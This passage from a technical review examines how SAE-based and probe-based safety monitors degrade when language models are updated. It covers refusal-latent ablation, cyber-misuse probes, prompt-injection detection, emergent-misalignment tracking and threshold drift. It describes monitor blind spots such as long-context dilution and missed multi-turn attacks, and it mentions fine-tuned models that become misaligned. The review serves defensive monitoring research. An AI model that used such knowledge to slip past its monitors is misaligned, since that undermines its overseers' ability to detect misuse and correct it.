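In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When they kept the base model but switched from pretraining text to chats, the unexplained variance rose by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. Both increases were very small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations.

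They then ran identical text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the overlap (intersection over union) between the two versions' active latents was only 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE uses 100 latents per token, so the versions shared roughly 18 to 67. The SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two activations, so the old dictionary captured part of what had changed.

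Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. Good reconstruction is not enough to show this, because if a concept's direction had moved, the old dictionary might still reconstruct the new direction by combining other latents.

Their experiment on refusal is stronger evidence, because it tests what the latents do. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they chose the 64 base-dictionary latents whose response to harmful requests most exceeded their response to harmless ones. A weighted sum of these latents' directions had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, but removing it from the activations still reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. They then chose 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activations, and only five were in both groups. Removing the best weighted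 sum of the second group's directions left about 70% of the replies safe.

Someone who had picked latents for harmful requests on the base model would therefore have picked mostly the wrong ones for the chat model, even though every latent kept its direction and its firing rule. But part of the difference may come from the prompt format. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template. Base models have no such template, so they recorded the base model's activations at a line break.

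If the owner knows what data an update will use, they may be able to predict which latents will change. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 817 mathematics problems. At the layer studied, 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change. Before fine-tuning, the researchers put worked solutions from the same data into the prompt and noted which latents responded. Of the 100 latents that changed most in this test, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. An owner could use the test to see whether the malware latent is at risk of changing. However, the test predicts changes in firing strength, and the researchers assume that latents usually keep their concepts after fine-tuning.

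### Five generations of training on a model's own output

Most transfer tests compare one old model with one new one, but Gupte and colleagues followed a dictionary through five successive updates. In each generation, Pythia 160M or Gemma-2-2B generated about 5 million tokens of text, and the researchers trained it on that text to produce the next generation. Repeated training like this tends to narrow the range of a model's output and remove rare patterns.

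Any further training could make a dictionary outdated, so they also trained a control series on real text, starting from the same model and using the same number of tokens and training steps in each generation. They define damage as the difference between the two series at the same generation. A positive value means that the model trained on its own output does worse.

The self-trained models clearly deteriorated. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times that of its control.

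On Pythia, the frozen dictionaries performed worse over the generations on reconstruction error, explained variance and L0. Performance declined for dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and for all three SAE designs, and the largest dictionary declined most. On Gemma, the layer 5 dictionary remained largely stable, the layer 12 dictionary developed a moderate gap, and the layer 19 dictionary developed a large and growing one. Late layers were also the most affected in Chopra's experiment and in *DLM-Scope*. These layers are closest to the output, which fine-tuning changes directly, but Gupte and colleagues did not identify a mechanism.

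Damage measures the extra error from training on synthetic text, so the results don't show how much a dictionary's error grows after ordinary training on real text. Suppose, for example, that the frozen dictionary's error is 10 on the original model, 12 on the control and 15 on the self-trained model. The damage is 3, but someone who updated from the original model to the self-trained one would see the error rise by 5.

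### Adapting the dictionary

Gupte and colleagues then continued training the original SAE on each generation's activations, separately for the two series. If the errors in the example fell to 10 on the control and 10.5 on the self-trained model, the gap would shrink from 3 to 0.5. The other 2.5 would be due to the old dictionary fitting the self-trained model worse than the control. In the experiment, this training removed most of the gap in reconstruction error and explained variance for both models, even in Gemma's late layer. A few latents could still reconstruct the new activations, so most of the gap came from the old dictionary's poor fit to them.

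Adapting an old SAE can also take little training. In the 2024 work on Mistral, after 5 million tokens of further training, the base SAE was about as good on the chat model as a new SAE trained on 800 million tokens. The further training also fixed the base SAE's reconstruction of unusually large activations.

Individual latents didn't always recover. Gupte and colleagues tested them on 35 classification tasks, such as recognizing a language, a profession or the topic of a news story. For each task, they trained one probe on only the best one, two or five latents and another on all the latents. On Pythia, the probes on few latents got worse over the generations relative to the control, especially those on a single latent, and adaptation didn't fix this. The probes on all the latents got little or no worse. The information was still there but had spread over more latents, which can happen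 when directions rotate within the space that a dictionary reconstructs.

In Gemma's middle layer, probes with few latents also got worse, but adaptation reversed most of the decline. Probing results in the late layer showed no clear trend, although reconstruction had worsened most there.

Two tests that ablate latents were also inconclusive. The first uses a classifier that relies on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession, and measures whether ablating the latents for that clue improves its predictions. Performance on this test fell in later generations, and adaptation didn't consistently restore it. The second measures whether ablating the latents for one class leaves the probes for other classes intact, and its results showed no consistent pattern.

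Gupte and colleagues ran each series only once per model, so their error bars reflect variation between runs of dictionary adaptation, not between runs of model training. A second Pythia series might have spread the information less. Gemma may also have changed less than its training settings suggest, because its weights were stored at low precision, which can round very small updates to zero. This makes effect sizes hard to compare across the two models.

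They also didn't train new SAEs from scratch on the later generations. If a new SAE had found single latents that worked as well as before, the problem would be the adaptation, which starts from the old latents and may get stuck near them. If it hadn't, then probably either the model had spread the information out or the dictionary method could no longer isolate it.

The probing test also reselects the best latents each time, so it doesn't track any particular labeled latent. Anyone who adapts a dictionary therefore has to recheck the old labels, even if reconstruction and probing scores have both recovered.

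### Crosscoders on base and chat models

A crosscoder learns from both versions of the model, so it avoids the question of whether an old dictionary still fits. Researchers have used crosscoders mainly to look for features that chat tuning adds. According to Galichin and colleagues, such studies have found that latents for apologies and tool use seem specific to the tuned model.

Some of these differences may come from the sparsity penalty, which can make a shared feature look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses such distortions. One crosscoder therefore isn't enough to conclude that a concept is new in the chat model and needs a new latent.

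Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model and using identical data. In both cases, most latents had decoder vectors of similar length in the base and tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialized latents, which then stabilized. Reinforcement learning changed fewer latents, but the changes continued throughout training.

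The models' behaviour shows the same contrast. On a test of common-sense questions outside the training data, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6% before tuning, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues used the basic crosscoder penalty, so they may have overcounted the latents specific to one model. This affects the contrast between the two methods less, because they used the same penalty for both. If the contrast holds more generally, an old dictionary should work better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

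### Reinforcement learning with a fixed dictionary

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used one dictionary to follow Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured how much each latent's average activation changed from the start of training to the end. About ten latents accounted for much of the change. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so most of the effect was again in late layers.

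The latents that became more active mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the beginnings of reasoning steps. When Du and colleagues added these latents' directions to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when they scored answers regardless of format. This phase of training therefore mostly taught the model to format answers it could already produce. Longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

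They kept the dictionary fixed but had trained it on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints together, so the experiment can't show how a dictionary fitted only to the original model would have done. Average activation can also stay the same when a latent's meaning changes. For example, a latent that fires at strength 1 on 50 examples before training and on 50 different ones afterwards has the same average.

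*SAEPO* (2026) tests a dictionary that the researchers had trained on web text, using Qwen3 1.7B Base, before the model was updated. They ran the same mathematics and programming answers through the model before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the cosine between activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932. Of the 1,000 latents that fired most often before reinforcement learning, 94.3% to 97.1% stayed in the top 1,000 afterwards.

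The drop in cosine is larger than it looks, because it means the share of squared length the dictionary can't account for rose from about 8% to 13%, even if every reconstruction is scaled optimally. The list of frequent latents is weak evidence about meaning, because a latent can stay on it while firing on different tokens, and a latent for malware requests would probably never have been on it. *SAEPO* uses the dictionary during reinforcement learning to decide which tokens deserve credit for a good answer, so ordinary reinforcement learning might change the latents more or less than *SAEPO* does.

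### What a reconstruction score can certify

If an old dictionary's error is nearly as low as that of a dictionary adapted to the new model, the old directions can still reconstruct the new model's typical activations on text like that used in the test. This is useful to know before using the dictionary as a whole, for example to get a rough picture of what an update changed.

The score can't show whether a rarely firing latent still works. Suppose the malware latent fires on one token in 100,000 and explains 10% of the variance on those tokens. If it stopped working and no other latent replaced it, the dictionary's unexplained variance would rise from, say, 25% to 25.0001%. If other latents did replace it, the score might not change at all. Prediction loss has the same weakness.

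The owner can test the latent directly with labelled requests, without training a new dictionary. They can run the same requests through the old and new models, encode both sets of activations with the frozen dictionary, and count how often the latent fires. If it fired on 160 of 200 malware requests before the update and on 90 afterwards, recall has fallen from 80% to 45%, regardless of the reconstruction error. The same comparison on harmless requests would reveal any new false alarms.

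Running both models on identical text isolates the change in the model, but a monitor also runs on the model's replies, which an update changes too. In experiments by Galichin and colleagues, switching to a different kind of text hurt reconstruction more than replacing the model did. If the monitor covers replies, its owner should therefore test it on newly labeled replies from the new model.

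## Monitors built on features and probes, in trials and in use

Google DeepMind faced several of these changes at once when it built monitors for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their task resembles the malware monitor's, but they started from labelled examples instead of a dictionary. The task is difficult because many harmful requests look like ordinary security work, such as searching one's own code for weaknesses.

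### Long prompts and multi-turn chats

The attacks in the training data were prompts of under 10,000 tokens and multi-turn chats. The test data added much longer prompts, made by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest design, a linear probe, scores every token and averages the scores. As with averages over whole turns, a short harmful request barely changes the average in a very long prompt. An alternative takes the highest value of a short running average, which a long prompt can't dilute. But that maximum tends to rise with the length of the prompt, so longer prompts cause more false alarms. If harmless text crosses the threshold on average once in a million tokens, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens sets off the alarm about 59% of the time.

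An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but its weights still add up to 1, so a long prompt can dilute its score too. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas. Their selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table shows its error rates alongside those of other designs and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to judge the requests itself:

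| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
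| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

In these results, the attention probe raised no alarms on harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that it raises too many alarms on long prompts. Training it on long prompts fixed the problem but required 22 times the training resources. The selected probe did almost as well without long training examples.

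Multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect. These chats begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, so there may be no short passage that reveals the attack. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, even though its training data included such chats. The probe that missed the fewest also flagged three quarters of the harmless chats about security. These false-alarm rates are rough, since all of them are multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only 61 chats.

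A monitor can have a low overall error rate despite failures like these. Kramár and colleagues rank monitors by a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and refusing ordinary users is a serious problem. By this measure, the selected probe has an error of 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%, though it misses a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

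Combining the probe with the language model, Flash, also gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Flash judged only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain.

### Monitors in use

Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this deployment, but do not say which probe design it uses.

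OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers monitor the family's two larger models, Sol and Terra, during text generation. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check is complete. The classifiers also help decide which conversations a reasoning model that is more expensive to run should examine for biological or cybersecurity risks. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. On deliberately difficult test cases, the full monitoring system detected 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. These figures don't show how many cases the activation classifiers would have missed by themselves.

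OpenAI also monitors its own training runs. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token a model generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. The full monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Because the weights keep changing during reinforcement learning, a classifier fitted at the start could become outdated before the run ends. OpenAI doesn't explain how it keeps the classifiers calibrated.

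OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's later model Astra by checking its written reasoning and actions, rather than its activations, for unauthorized behaviour.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifier models, and the combination worked better than the classifiers alone. It also uses two stages, and the first can flag more exchanges because it sends suspicious ones to the second instead of refusing them.

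Google's and Anthropic's monitors are thus probes on activations. OpenAI's term "activation classifier" could mean a probe on activations or on SAE latents, and its description of the design doesn't specify which. None of these documents describes an alarm based on individual SAE latents, but such alarms may exist, since laboratories publish few details of their safeguards.

In a two-stage design, the second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but never receives the cases the first stage misses. If a first-stage probe stops detecting a kind of request, the second stage receives fewer cases.

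### Probes compared with SAE latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the preference for probes. It compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers trained on activations across more than a hundred labelled datasets, including under conditions that should favour latents, such as few examples, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. The classifiers on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement.

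In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with SAE latents for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it hadn't been trained on. The best single latent was much worse. A group of latents could fit the training data but did less well than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

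The evidence is mixed. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared several kinds of monitor at OpenAI and found that probes on SAE latents outperformed probes on raw activations. When extra computation is available, they recommend instead prompting the model with a description of the monitoring task and probing the resulting activations.

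All three studies used labels to choose latents or to fit a classifier on them. When labels are available, an SAE is at a disadvantage because its latents leave out whatever is in the reconstruction error, while a probe can use the whole activation. But someone can browse an SAE's dictionary for concepts that nobody thought to label, and then collect examples of them. This makes an SAE useful for deciding what to monitor, even if the finished monitor is a probe.

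### Prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. A monitor that detects these instructions may need to keep a record of them, because the agent might not act on them until hundreds of tokens later.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tests how long the signal lasts. The researchers took records of an agent's work in banking, travel and office tasks, some with planted instructions and some without. They kept only attacks that had failed, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting harmful actions. They ran the records through a second model, Gemma-2-2B, and fitted probes to its activations and latents at the last token of the untrusted text. They then applied the same probes at positions up to 350 tokens later.

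Ordinary SAE latents gave one of the strongest signals of an injection at the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on. The slowest latents of a Persistent SAE, whose values fade gradually, gave a weaker signal at first but kept more of it. When the researchers asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred, pushing its activations along the slow latents' directions made "yes" more likely at every distance from the untrusted text, while directions from ordinary SAEs had small or opposite effects.

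The probes were trained only on activations from the end of the untrusted text. Some of the decline may therefore come from the probes, and fitting them at several distances would show how much. The trial used a model other than the agent as the reader, so it doesn't establish that these latents influence the agent.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, fitted linear probes to the activations of eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, at the point where the agent is about to respond. The probes had to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, regardless of whether the agent then obeyed it. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training, the probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures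 are slightly optimistic because the best layer was chosen by its score on the same test.

They also built a Chinese version of the test for Qwen3 8B:

| Training language | AUROC in English | AUROC in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The Chinese version keeps the structure of the English one, so the test changes only the language. The English probe also scored 0.965 on a mixture of two other injection datasets. The Chinese result is encouraging for an owner whose users write in many languages, although a fixed threshold could still let through more attacks in one language than in another.

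Probes trained on few examples fitted those examples well but did worse on unfamiliar ones, probably because they had learned accidental features of the training set. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, and 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909.

The two trials define their target differently. Dong and colleagues no longer count an injection that arrived two tool results ago, so a latent that was still active because of it would raise a false alarm by their labels. In the Persistent SAE trial, that persistence was the goal. Before choosing between fast and slow latents, a monitor's owner has to decide whether the alarm should indicate an attack at the current point or anywhere in the conversation so far.

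### Tracking misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from activations during training.

They began with seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the original model prompts that asked it to show the trait or its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. They kept these directions fixed. At every checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. A regression model then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these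 seven numbers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if the share was above 6%.

For comparison, they passed the average change in activations through an SAE trained on the original model and fitted regressions to its latents. The test covered 468 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three datasets that the regressions hadn't seen:

| Measurements | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
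|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Frozen SAE | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The difference between 1.8% and 31.8% overstates the advantage of the trait directions, because the regressions differ too. With a linear regression for both, the SAE missed about twice as many dangerous checkpoints as the trait directions did, at a similar false-alarm rate. Other regressions made the SAE's result worse, with up to 41.9% missed. The SAE was also applied to differences between averages, though it was trained to reconstruct single activations. Der and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE reconstructs even plain averages poorly.

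The choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with a random forest, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The trait monitor's results also depended on more than how far the activations moved. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the harmless version moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous one. The monitor separated the two, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

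The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous training runs, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The monitor is mainly useful for deciding when to run a slower and more expensive test of behaviour.

### Thresholds that stop fitting

Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated the monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices without changing the original weights. When they applied it to fully fine-tuned models without recalibrating it, it still usually ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But the old threshold no longer worked well and missed about 21.5% of the dangerous checkpoints.

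A small shift in scores can cause this. Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless messages follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of these messages. If an update raises all harmless scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new average, and the false-alarm rate becomes 3.4%. On a million harmless messages a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 34,000. Someone who sees only the number of alarms might conclude that misuse has more than tripled.

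A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose that malicious messages score 4 on average, with the same spread, and that an update lowers every score by half a standard deviation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 1% | 0.24% |
| Malicious messages detected | 95% | 88% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 |

If one message in ten thousand is malicious, the daily alarms fall from about 10,100 to about 2,500, while the number of missed attacks rises from about 5 to about 12 in every hundred. The monitor appears to have improved because nearly all of the alarms that disappeared were false.

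AUROC can't reveal either problem if all scores move together, because it depends only on their order. This limits what some published tests can show. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) freezes monitors and applies them to models after routine updates, such as quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In 120 tests with one quantization method, AUROC dropped by an average of 0.006, and only one test had a drop of at least 0.05, which the paper counts as large. That is good evidence that the monitors still ranked inputs correctly, but an owner would still have to check whether the old threshold gave the same number of false alarms.

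The Gemini probes had the same problem before any update, because Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds using only short prompts. Some errors on long prompts may come from the threshold rather than from the probe's inability to distinguish attacks from other prompts.

### Probes that move between models

A probe normally works on only one model, because another model's activations use different coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length.

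Their remedy is to describe an activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors. If u is the activation for a new text and v the activation for an anchor, the angle is

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Bakker and Louizos first join the activations from all layers into one long vector, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond between models. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size. They train the probe on these angles in one model and freeze it. To use it on another model, they only have to run the anchor texts through that model, and they need no new labels.

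In one trial, the probes had to detect unsafe answers to prompts from two datasets. The table gives the AUROC on the model a probe was trained on, on other models from the same pool of six, and on three models from outside the pool:

| Prompts | Same model | Others in the pool | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
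| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures for the three outside models are uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of those models' answers were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. The failure was clearer for probes that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. On GPT-OSS 20B, the frozen probes scored 0.524, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, so the information was present but not where the frozen probes measured.

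Anchors also help when a model is updated. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on examples of refusals, the anchored probes lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. Geometry may explain part of this. If an update rotates all activations together, an ordinary probe points in the wrong direction, but the angles between the activations for texts and anchors stay the same, provided the anchors are rerun through the updated model. Rotation can't be the whole explanation, because anchored probes that used a single layer held up less well than those that used all layers.

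Most of these results are also AUROCs. Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes detected when 10% false alarms were allowed, and detection fell more on moving to another model than one would expect from the AUROC. Someone who moves a probe would therefore still need labelled examples from the new model, at least to test the threshold.

### Checks and what they miss

No single check covers all of these failures:

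| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled requests placed in short, medium and very long contexts | A signal that fades in long prompts, or false alarms that increase with length | Kinds of request that aren't in the test set |
| Scores on known harmless messages | A threshold that now flags too many or too few of them | Malicious messages that have started to score lower |
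| Reconstruction error and L0, for monitors on SAE latents | Activations that the dictionary fits poorly | A rare latent that no longer fires, absorption, or an outdated threshold |
| Retesting after each update | Changes caused by new weights or lower precision | Changes in what users write between updates |

The averaging probe on Gemini looked acceptable on short prompts, but the first check would have exposed its failure. That check can still miss failures on kinds of examples it doesn't include. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted their monitor without three datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, so a monitor can depend heavily on one kind of example. The test set also has to be large enough to estimate recall precisely. If an alarm fires on 45 of 50 malware requests at one length, its true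 recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

Reconstruction error and L0 need no labels, so an owner can track them continuously. The energy score combines similar signals. A rise in reconstruction error or L0 is a reason to run the labelled tests, but it may only mean that users have switched to an unfamiliar subject. Both can also stay level after the malware latent has failed, as with old dictionaries on updated models. A probe on raw activations has no reconstruction error, but its owner can track the distribution of its scores instead.

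Developers should also retest a monitor after model changes that they may not think of as updates, such as quantization. Tests on ordinary inputs can't measure the risk that a user or the model itself will deliberately evade the monitor.

How to respond to a failed check depends on what has changed. If the monitor still ranks malicious messages above harmless ones, a new threshold may be enough. The owner can score recent messages known to be harmless, set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it, and confirm on labelled attacks that recall has recovered. If the ranking has deteriorated, the monitor needs refitting. Nghiem and colleagues' random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint when they moved it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After they refitted it on examples from that model, it missed 16.4%.

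Refitting a probe takes little work if the owner has kept the labelled texts, because they can be run through the new model to get new activations for the old labels. For a monitor on SAE latents, the owner can use the same texts to find which latents now respond to malware, but if the dictionary no longer fits, the owner must also adapt or retrain it and check the labels again. Sometimes neither remedy is enough. When Nghiem and colleagues started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor failed to detect it, and recalibration didn't restore a usable balance between missed cases and false alarms.
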